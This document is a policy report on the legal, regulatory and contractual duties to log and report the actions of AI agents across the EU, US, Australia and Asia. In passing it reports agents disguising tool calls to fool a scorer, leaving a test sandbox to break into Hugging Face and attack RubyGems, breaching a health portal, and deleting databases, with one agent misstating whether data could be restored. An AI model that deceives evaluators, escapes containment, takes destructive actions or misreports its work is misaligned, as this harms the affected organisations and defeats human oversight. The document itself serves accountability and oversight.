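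The breach of fundamental rights is the one that matters for hiring. If the screening agent has been rejecting women because they are women, that could be a serious incident although nobody has been physically hurt. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than these limits:

| Incident | Latest report after awareness |
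|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach that harms people's collective interests in several member states. Discrimination by a screening agent sold across Europe might qualify, and the provider would then have two days to report it. The provider may send an incomplete report first and fill in the rest later.

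These deadlines probably put more pressure on log design than Article 12 does. A provider can't assess a causal link in 15 days, let alone two, if it has to ask forty employers for logs, each in a different format. During its investigation, it also must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it has told the authorities first. Editing an agent's standing instructions could be enough to do that, so before anyone tries a fix, the provider should save the exact version that was running.

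The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that should let authorities spot harmful patterns. The system works only if someone notices the incident. A single rejected applicant will rarely see a pattern, so the provider and the employers will have to look for one in the logs.

Breaching the logging duties can cost a provider or an operator up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A company that handed over a doctored log would risk the second fine. But the authority would first have to detect the change, and nothing in Article 12 makes that possible.

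### The unfinished standards

Two technical standards are meant to fill in the details that Article 12 leaves open. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, are writing ISO/IEC 24970, a general standard on logging for AI systems. CEN, the European standards body, is writing prEN 18229-1, which refers to the international standard and adapts it to the Act. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) explains that a European standard of this kind can create a presumption of conformity, meaning that a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Providers may still comply in other ways.

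Smith reported in June 2026 that the international standard was at the final-draft stage and the European one was at the enquiry stage, when national members comment. The planned publication dates are 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 and 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply. The European draft went out for enquiry in May 2026, 15 months later than the planned date of February 2025.

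That draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability for the purposes of Article 12. The logs must let a provider or an authority reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it operated in conformity with the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. For the screening agent, the logs must at least show which model, instructions and tools were live on a given day. The definition still doesn't cover on whose authority the agent acted or who was responsible, so a log could satisfy it without recording two of the three things that traceability has meant so far.

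The draft's examples of events come mostly from industrial machinery and data systems: temperature readings, devices switching off, changes in accuracy, and changes in security status. They don't include tool calls, but the definition of an event is broad enough to cover them. The definition also includes an expected change that does not occur, so a provider could log a missing approval as an event instead of leaving an ambiguous blank field.

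CEN's draft also requires stricter logging when the possible harm is greater. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until people can identify that harm and attribute it, which could be much longer than six months.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the earlier public draft of the international standard, comes closer to how agents work. The sources it lists for a log include messages between a system and its components, and handoffs of decisions between AI systems. Logging functions must be able to link events where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. The draft recommends timestamps but does not require them. The provider must justify in writing which events it logs and explain what happens if the log runs out of memory.

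The ISO/IEC draft requires the organisation to identify its own requirements for protecting the integrity of its logs. It lists checking the data for tampering as something logging "can include". VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, adds that logs must capture errors and how the system handled them, including retries and escalation to a person. That would help with one of the harder problems in tracing agents, at least if a blocked attempt counts as an error.

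A company building an agent now could reasonably use these drafts as a checklist, but they aren't settled, so a vendor can't truthfully claim that its product conforms to a finished European standard for Article 12.

### Was the delay justified?

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Stand-alone systems under Annex III, including the screening agent, now have until 2 December 2027. Systems embedded in regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

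The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the classification rule and Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, but they bind only providers of high-risk systems, so they presumably have little practical effect until the classification rule applies.

According to the amendment's recitals, legislators delayed the requirements because the standards, guidance and national authorities were late, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected. That concern is reasonable for logging too, because a provider that built its system for August 2026 would have had to guess what "appropriate" traceability meant, and might have had to rebuild it a year later.

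Logging depends less on a technical standard than most of the high-risk requirements do. A provider can record an agent's inputs, tool calls and results, and keep them for six months, without waiting for a standards committee to define what counts as an event. The legislators could have let that basic duty start on time and postponed the rest. Because they postponed logging too, the Act does not guarantee that a log will exist for someone whom an agent rejects in early 2027.

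The delay can also last much longer for a particular product. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are exempt from the new requirements until the design changes significantly. A screening agent that goes on sale to private employers in November 2027 might therefore stay exempt for years. Agents change often, and swapping the underlying model looks like a significant change, but the relevant recital gives no example that settles this.

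On balance, the late standards justify postponing the full set of requirements, but they are a weak reason to postpone the duty to keep any logs at all.

### Duties for the most capable models

The amendment didn't delay the separate rules for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. A model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards that designation. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these providers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". It sets no fixed deadline and doesn't require providers to log each tool call, though a provider without traces would find it hard to document what its agent did.

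The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a provider to withdraw a model, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

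In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the EU AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

The high-risk rules would not have covered the July intrusion at Hugging Face, but the duty to report serious incidents probably did, as Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute the Act's scope. An obvious ground for dispute is Article 2, which exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Herbosch and Bastians also warn that future incidents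 may not be reportable.

The Act is also unclear about how serious an incident must be before a report is required. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal incident report about its agents' attack on RubyGems. The Office knew about the attack and was in contact with the company.

### What the screening agent must be able to produce

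Suppose a provider puts the screening agent on the market after the December 2027 deadline and runs it on its own servers. The agent rejects an applicant in January 2028, and in March the applicant asks the employer for an explanation.

The employer has to explain what part the agent played and what the decision was mainly based on. To do that, it needs a record of the application as the agent received it, the selection criteria, the score, the outcome, and whether a recruiter reviewed the rejection. The Act doesn't list any of these as log fields, but without them the employer would have to guess at the explanation.

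If the applicant also complains to the national authority, the authority can demand the provider's logs and technical documentation. The provider should be able to use these to show which version of the agent was running in January, and that it was doing the job the provider had sold it for. If the logs suggest that the agent treated a whole group of applicants unlawfully, the provider must report it within 15 days, or possibly within two. The provider doesn't have to produce the model's reasoning, a signed log or the full delegation chain.

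The six-month minimum for keeping logs ended in July. If an applicant first complains in August, both companies may already have lawfully deleted theirs, unless the system's purpose required keeping them longer. CEN's draft would require longer retention if losing the job counts as irreversible harm.

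## What do other laws, regulators and courts require?

Hospitals and stockbrokers can't wait until December 2027 to decide what their agents should log. Older record-keeping rules for health care and finance already apply to any software that opens a patient's file or writes to a customer, even though the rules don't mention AI agents.

### Rules that never mention agents

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, binds hospitals, clinics, health insurers and their contractors. It requires them to give each user of systems that hold electronic patient data a unique name or number for identifying and tracking that user. It also requires "audit controls", mechanisms that record and examine activity in those systems.

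Suppose twelve receptionists at a clinic share a scheduling agent. The agent logs into the patient database through a single service account, an account made for software instead of a person. One receptionist asks the agent for the file of a neighbour he has no reason to look up. The agent fetches it, and the database records that the service account read the file at 14:02.

The clinic's privacy officer can't tell from this entry which of the twelve receptionists made the request, or whether anyone did. Each receptionist has a personal login, but the agent bypasses it. The clinic has therefore given twelve people access to patient data without identifiers that track them, which breaks the first provision. It also has a problem with the second, because the officer can't detect misuse by any particular person by examining the log.

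As in the email example, the clinic needs a credential that names both the person and the agent, or a harness log that links each query to a receptionist. The rule defines a "user" as a person or entity with authorised access. The receptionists certainly meet that definition, but lawyers could argue about whether the agent does.

This arrangement seems to be common. *The Attribution Gap* (Kolhe, 2026) describes business teams connecting agents to accounting and personnel systems through generic service accounts. The paper's claim that every AI regulation leads back to identity is correct for this rule, though it is partly a sales argument, since Kolhe works on agent products at Okta, which sells identity software.

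The US health department proposed a stricter HIPAA Security Rule in January 2025 but has not finalised it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS updates HIPAA rulemaking timeframes* (2026) reports that the department moved its target for finalising it from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists the rule under "long term actions". Paubox's *HHS pushes final HIPAA Security Rule update to 2027* adds that the department could still revise or withdraw the proposal, and that the current rule remains in force.

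The delay to the HIPAA Security Rule update makes little difference to the clinic, because unique user identification is already a "required" specification. According to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule update delayed until 2027*, the proposal would end the distinction between required specifications and "addressable" ones, which allow an organisation to justify an alternative. The proposal would also require an inventory of technology assets, which might force the clinic to find out how many agents it has.

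The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets stricter record-keeping rules for broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. They must keep their business communications for at least three years. If an agent emails a customer about a trade, the firm must keep the email just as it would keep one from an employee. Electronic records must be in a form that nobody can overwrite, or in a system that keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion. This comes close to requiring tamper-evident storage, and the EU AI Act has no equivalent requirement.

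The rule protects what the firm stores but is less clear about how much of an agent's run the firm must store. An email to a customer is plainly a communication, but a tool call or a note from one sub-agent to another is harder to classify.

FINRA, the industry body that supervises American broker-dealers, addressed AI agents for the first time in its December 2025 oversight report. FINRA regards its rules as technology-neutral, so a firm remains responsible for compliance when it uses generative AI, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The new risks listed in the report include agents that act without human sign-off, exceed their intended authority or are hard to audit, and FINRA urges firms to log prompts and outputs, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*.

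A firm that ignored that guidance would not automatically break a rule, but the duties to supervise staff and keep records are binding, and the firm would struggle to show that it had supervised an agent whose prompts it never saved. The law firm Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report signals a supervisory reckoning for autonomous AI* goes further and advises firms to ensure that any automated response to a security threat is logged, supervised and reversible. Reversibility is a sensible precaution, but no record-keeping rule requires it.

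The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and investment firms since January 2025. Its technical standards come closest to describing the log that an agent needs. They require firms to limit shared accounts as far as possible and ensure that users can be identified for their actions at all times. Firms must also protect logs from tampering and deletion, synchronise their clocks and detect failures of the logging system. Detecting these failures would help with a problem that Nian and colleagues left open, because an auditor who finds no blocked attempt in a log could at least check whether the log was working.

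DORA also sets the shortest deadline among the rules discussed here. A firm must send its first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The final report, due weeks later, must explain the root cause. If a bank's agent sent thousands of wrong payments, the bank could write the first notice from its payment records, but it would need the agent's trace to explain the cause in the final report.

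### Incident reports from frontier developers

Two American states have laws governing the companies that develop the most capable models. Both require developers to report certain incidents, but neither requires them to keep a log of what an agent did.

California's SB 53 has been binding since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The report must contain:

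- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain statement describing it
- whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

New York's RAISE Act, which becomes binding on 1 January 2027, requires much the same information but allows only 72 hours to report it after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer that investigates slowly gets more time to report, because the 72 hours start at that determination and not at the first alert.

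California defines an incident narrowly. Most of its categories involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, and no one has reported that the Hugging Face intrusion caused any of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

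OpenAI's agents disguised some tool calls, apparently to fool a scorer, but it is far from obvious that this meets every part of the definition. Settling that would require the agents' transcripts, which only the developer holds. The state therefore depends on the developer to keep the transcripts, read them, and conclude that it has something to report.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no logging rule for agents, but it can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices and demand the documents it needs. In October, CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

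These demands are binding on the companies that receive them, and they can cover much more than the four items in a California report. An FTC lawyer could compare a company's public statements about its safeguards with its internal alerts from the same week. But a subpoena can only obtain records the company has kept, so it can't recover a tool call that the harness has discarded.

### Rules and guidance for agents

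Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance on agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. It recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and data before deployment, and requiring human approval at checkpoints such as payments or irreversible deletions. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a person or department responsible for the agent.

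A company that followed this advice would fix most of the problem at the twelve-receptionist clinic and have a good chance of avoiding deletions like the one at PocketOS. But the framework is voluntary, so the companies most likely to follow it are probably those that already worry about their agents.

China's Cybersecurity Law is also binding but much less specific. It requires network operators to record network activity and security events and to keep the logs for at least six months. An agent's traffic falls within that duty, but the resulting log might show only which machines communicated and when. China's labelling measures, binding since September 2025, also require providers to put their name or code into the metadata of AI-generated files. This label helps trace a document to the service that produced it, but it can't show who told an agent to send the document.

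Australia became interested in reporting rules after an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to the country's health care system in June 2026. The breach was not disclosed until September, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

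On 10 November, the Australian government announced plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review of the breach. But the review recommends only that officials consider time limits for reporting, and sets no rule or start date, according to *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026).

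The parliamentary committee's final report followed on 24 November. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) summarises its Recommendation 22 as requiring that the law be able to hold a person or company accountable when an agent performs a task for which that person or company would otherwise be responsible. Neely, an Australian consultant, concludes that the quality of the records becomes the company's own problem, since the agent can never be the defendant. That inference is reasonable, but Neely's summary of the recommendation doesn't mention records. None of the committee's more than 40 recommendations is law, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

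In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting and liability among the gaps in regulation.

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to shut their systems down and to report a "covered incident" within 15 days.

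The bill's evidence rules are stricter than California's. If the department ordered a company to act after an incident, the company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that define the trained model) and its telemetry. Officials would check compliance by audit, on-site inspection or other forensic review. Disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

But the duty to preserve begins only with the order, by which time a company might already have deleted the useful logs, and the bill doesn't define "telemetry". The definition of a covered incident also excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a structured test, so a company could argue that the exclusion applies, and the department could reply that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox. The drafters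 almost certainly didn't have this case in mind, because the text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Congress would do well to clarify whether the exclusion covers agents that leave the sandbox before it passes the bill.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a related proposal, would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

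Colorado has gone further than Congress, although its law focuses more on decisions about people than on agents. It replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before the original took effect. Kolhe described the March draft as shifting from impact assessments to transparency, record-keeping and consumer rights, with only the state's attorney general able to enforce it. The replacement applies from 1 January 2027 and covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. It would cover an agent that screens job applicants, but not one that deletes a company's database. Companies must keep records of their compliance for at least three years.

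### How liability rewards records

Most of these rules involve a regulator. A person harmed by an agent may care more about compensation, and to win it, they usually have to prove what the agent did. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that the law on agents still has essential liability gaps, especially for model developers.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive closes part of that gap. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs on the maker's servers. It binds companies through each member state's national law. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, so both a model vendor and the company that built the harness could be defendants.

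If a family buys an agent to tidy its computer files and the agent deletes fifteen years of photographs, the family can claim for the loss, because the directive covers the destruction of data not used professionally. PocketOS couldn't have claimed under the directive for its lost database, because only natural persons can claim and the data was for business.

The family must normally prove that the agent was defective, that the family suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. "Defective" means, roughly, less safe than people are entitled to expect. The family has a list of missing files and the time they disappeared, but the maker has the instructions, the tool calls and any record of a confirmation.

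The disclosure rules address this imbalance. Once the family has presented enough facts to make its claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the evidence in an accessible form, so the maker may have to turn thousands of harness events into a timeline that a judge can follow. The maker can also ask the court for evidence that the family holds.

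If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the agent was defective. The same presumption applies if the family shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. Deleting a photo archive when the family asked the agent to rename some folders may well count as an obvious malfunction, in which case the family might not need the maker's log.

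A claimant who proves a defect must also show that it caused the loss, but the court presumes this link if the damage is typical of the defect. For example, lost photographs are typical of a defect that makes an agent run deletion commands without asking.

The family might also be unable to interpret the record, even if the maker discloses everything. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the family shows that they are likely. Under the directive's recitals, a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to prove this difficulty.

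The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, and a good trace helps it do so. The trace might show that the agent listed the folders it was going to delete, warned that the deletion was permanent, and waited until somebody in the family approved it. A maker that had logged only the names of tool calls would have trouble proving this.

Under the directive, a maker that kept no records is less likely to be penalised than one that withholds them. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the maker's disposal, so a maker that logged nothing could argue that it had withheld nothing. The family would then need one of the other presumptions. The family has three years to sue after it learns, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the maker can generally remain liable for ten years after the product goes on the market. A maker that deletes its logs after six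 months, the basic minimum in the EU AI Act, could therefore lose its best defence long before it is sued.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The passenger had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for it, rejecting the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Kolhe thinks the case exposed a missing authorization trail, because Air Canada couldn't show who had configured the chatbot. But even a perfect trail to a named employee wouldn't have helped the airline, since the passenger only had to prove what the chatbot told him.

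Screenshots won't be enough when the victim couldn't see what the system did to cause the harm. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a driver was using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system in 2019 when his car hit and killed Naibel Benavides Leon. Her family wanted the car's data on the crash, but Tesla said it couldn't find it. A specialist working for the family examined the car's computer, a source independent of Tesla's own records, and found signs that the car had sent the data to Tesla within minutes of the collision. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Autopilot is not an agent in the sense used here, but anyone investigating an agent would recognize the dispute over evidence.

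### When a record convicts its keeper

The Tesla case also shows why a company might prefer to have no record. Lawyers for an injured person can use a log to show what went wrong, who knew about it and when. OpenAI's alerts from May and June 2026 helped it reconstruct the Hugging Face incident, but they also show that staff had seen forbidden internet access weeks before the break-in. A company that had never looked for such access would have had fewer embarrassing documents, though its safety programme would have been worse.

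Incident laws can make this worse because the reporting deadline starts to run when the developer discovers an incident. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more events, have to decide more often whether to report them, and create more evidence that it sometimes decided wrongly.

American courts can punish a party for losing electronic evidence that it should have kept once it expected a lawsuit, but the harshest penalties apply only if the party intended to deprive the other side of that evidence. These rules do little about a company that chose, years earlier, not to record its agents' tool calls.

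Binding record-keeping rules are more effective here because they remove the choice. No broker-dealer can decide that customer emails are too risky to keep, so none gains an advantage over its competitors by keeping less. Confidentiality can also help. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, which gives them less reason to fear reporting honestly. The exemption wouldn't necessarily keep the underlying logs out of a lawsuit.

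No equivalent rule covers an agent that deletes a family's photographs. Its maker has to weigh the chance that a trace will clear the maker against the chance that it will be the family's best evidence. A maker that believes its product is good usually has an incentive to keep the trace, since the presumptions favour the family when the evidence is hard to follow. A maker with doubts about its product has the opposite incentive, even though its customers most need the record.

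### Shared demands and differences

The rules in these fields overlap on responsibility, and none of them lets a company avoid it by blaming the agent. They differ much more on which agents they cover and how quickly somebody has to act.

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | What it covers | Main time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | Binding; 2025 changes only proposed | Systems holding patient data | No stated period for raw activity logs |
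| SEC record-keeping rules | Binding | Broker-dealers' business records | Three years for communications |
| DORA | Binding | EU financial firms | First notice four hours after classification |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December 2026 | Products, including software | Three years to sue, generally within ten |
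| Colorado's replacement law | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Automated decisions about people | Three years for compliance records |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Binding | Network operators | Six months for network logs |
| Singapore's agentic framework | Guidance | Organisations deploying agents | None |
| Australia's Recommendation 22 | Proposal | People and companies using agents | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal | Largest AI companies | 15 days |

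The sector rules are the most useful for identifying who was behind an action, because they were written for organisations where many people share the same systems. Frontier laws require much less detail about any single action, but they cover developers outside healthcare and brokerage. Liability law covers the widest range of products and lets each company decide which fields to record, so a company learns whether its records are adequate only after someone sues.

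None of the binding rules in the table expressly requires a record of the full delegation chain. HIPAA and DORA come close, since both require organisations to identify users. A bank could meet DORA's wording by logging the employee who started an agent, even if it left out the three sub-agents between that employee and the payment. But the bank would then struggle to write the root-cause report if one of those sub-agents had changed the account number.

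## What records do buyers of AI agents ask for?

A lawsuit can test an agent's records, but customers can ask about them before signing and can refuse to buy.

Large software purchases tend to follow similar steps. The buyer first sends the supplier a questionnaire, which might ask whether the agent logs its tool calls and how long the supplier keeps the logs. Because a supplier can answer "yes" without proof, the buyer also asks for an outside auditor's report or a certificate. It then writes the promises it cares about into the contract. A missing log is then a breach, and the buyer may be able to withhold payment or end the contract. Audit rights let the buyer check the logs while the agent is in use.

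A salesperson may offer a full audit trail when the contract requires only "reasonable logging". The buyer will then probably get only reasonable logging.

### The US government's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which much of the US government buys. In March and June 2026, it published drafts of a clause for purchases of large language models. GSA's June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), left open whether a formal rule or a quicker "deviation" from existing regulations would follow.

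GSA chose the deviation, which took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts, and that it remains policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA planned to include the clause in a 6 November update to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts. The law firm Bradley (2026) wrote of an earlier planned update that suppliers would have 60 days to accept the clause or risk losing their contracts.

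The final clause expressly covers "agentic" systems that the government buys. It generally leaves out tools that a contractor uses only internally, so an agent that helps a consultant draft a report for an agency would usually be exempt.

The most specific wording on agents is in the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A system that uses reasoning, retrieval or agentic processes must "summarize intermediary steps from data input to data output" and make the summary available in an audit trail. The summary must include at least:

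- the processing actions and decision points
- which model the system chose for the work, and why
- how it retrieved data, with links to the sources and relevant excerpts.

The June draft kept a duty of this kind, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Will's account of the final clause doesn't mention it, so suppliers should check the issued text before building systems to meet the draft.

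A summary is much weaker than a trace. Suppose an agency's agent looks up a benefit claimant and emails her. "Checked the file and notified the claimant" might meet the draft's requirements, but it leaves out the search terms, the address and the text of the email. The draft also doesn't require the summary to say who gave the instruction or approved the message. And it allows the AI system to write the summary, which is risky given that Replit's agent was wrong about whether its user could restore his database. An agency would do better to ask for the harness's record of tool calls as well.

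The June draft made the supplier's task harder. Its requirements include audit logs that track processing "without capturing or displaying actual government data" (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The claimant's file and the email are government data, so the supplier would have to give the agency an audit trail with excerpts from sources while keeping those excerpts out of its own logs.

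It could probably do this by splitting the record. The supplier's log would hold times, tool names and an identifier for the run, and a separate store that only the agency can open would hold the content. But if the agency never sets up its store, nobody can check what the email said.

### Incidents, exports and deletion

Under the March draft, a supplier must notify the contracting officer and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of discovering a confirmed or suspected security incident. It must then send daily updates until it resolves the incident, and preserve relevant logs and forensic images for at least 90 days. Pullin and colleagues found these terms unchanged in June. The final clause has a 72-hour limit for reporting material violations of the clause itself, which could include violations that aren't security incidents.

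The 90 days run from the incident, so they could expire before anyone discovers it. The public learned of the OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health portal about three months after it happened. An agency should ask for a longer period or copy the logs to its own systems as the agent runs.

The March draft requires suppliers to let agencies export their data in open formats such as JSON, with the relationships in the data intact. It also counts logs as government data, apart from purely technical figures such as processing times. For an agent, this should mean that an export keeps the links between steps, so the agency can see which query led to which email.

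When the contract ends, the supplier must delete the government's data, including those logs, and certify the deletion, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. An agency that discovers a problem a month later may have no evidence unless it exported the logs first. The supplier may also have lost the evidence that would have cleared it.

The clause also affects companies further down the supply chain. The supplier has to show compliance through its subcontracts, attestations from subcontractors and a record of its own checks. An attestation is just a signed statement, so an agency could receive a model vendor's assurance that it keeps proper logs without ever seeing a log. Letson and colleagues note that the June draft also excused suppliers from disclosing source code and trade secrets, which might make it hard to inspect the harness that writes the record.

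But the final clause overrides conflicting terms of service. If a model vendor's standard terms would prevent the supplier from meeting the clause, the supplier needs a different agreement with that vendor.

The government can run its own automated tests of the model and, under the final clause, suspend the model's use at any time. Tests can show that an agent behaves badly today, but not what it did last month. The duty to give notice of changes is more useful for reconstructing past actions. The June draft required suppliers to give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model, which would give the agency its own dated list of the models behind its agent.

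### Other public buyers' terms

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies in April 2025 to negotiate terms on data ownership, portability and continued monitoring when they buy AI, but its memorandum, M-25-22, doesn't prescribe a log of an agent's actions. Another OMB memorandum, M-26-04 from December 2025, requires agencies buying language models to obtain documents such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model or system. These documents would help an agency choose a product, but would be little use to someone investigating a particular email that an agent sent.

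OMB's 2021 memorandum on event logging, M-21-31, is far more exact. It calls for an accurate timestamp, an event type, a device identifier and a session or transaction number, plus the user and the command where appropriate. It set retention for most kinds of log at 12 months in searchable storage and another 18 months in cheaper storage, a total of 30 months, or about ten times the 90 days in GSA's draft.

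M-21-31 predates today's agents, and its categories cover areas such as networks, operating systems and identity systems, so logs that follow it may not include the instruction that led an agent to run a command. Its requirements also apply to agencies, not suppliers, so an agency whose agent runs on a supplier's servers still needs a contract that requires the supplier to provide the event logs.

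In the EU, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission has written model clauses for AI purchases, which it updated in March 2025. One version is for high-risk systems and a lighter one is for everything else. The high-risk version requires the supplier to build in automatic logging, keep the logs under its control, cooperate with audits and help the buyer explain individual decisions to the people affected.

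The clauses are voluntary. They follow the AI Act closely, so they are also vague about which events to log. But they let buyers get logs by contract before the Act requires any. A city that buys a system for assessing benefit claims in early 2027, for example, would get them months earlier.

### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 examine

A private company often starts by asking for a SOC 2 report rather than writing its own clause from scratch. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

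Every SOC 2 report covers security. When reviewing logs, the accountant checks whether the supplier monitors its systems for anomalies and responds to them, perhaps by picking 25 alerts and confirming that staff followed up on each one. A supplier could do well on this review with excellent records of its engineers' logins but no record of what its agent did to customers' accounts.

Suppliers can add further criteria. The most relevant is "processing integrity", which covers whether a system's processing is complete, accurate and authorised. A buyer should check whether the report includes this criterion and whether the supplier's description of its system mentions the agent.

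ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. One of its controls requires the organisation to decide at which stages of a system's life to record event logs, and to record them at least while the system is in use. But the organisation largely decides what counts as an event, and it can exclude a control if it justifies doing so.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a supplier has a process for making decisions about logging. Neither the certificate nor a SOC 2 report shows what an agent did at a given time, or whether the supplier could find out. AIUC-1, a newer standard linked to insurance, focuses more directly on agents.

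### What customers can take away

Buyers can often learn more from suppliers' documentation than from their certificates. The defaults below come from documentation published in 2025 and early 2026, and suppliers change them often.

Amazon's Bedrock service, which hosts models for other companies, can save the full text of each model call to the customer's own storage, but this is off by default. OpenAI's developer platform stored responses, including any tool calls the model requested, for 30 days by default. Microsoft's standard audit log kept records for 180 days. The log's entries for the Copilot assistant showed who used it, when, and which files it drew on. The text of the conversation was in a different system with its own retention settings.

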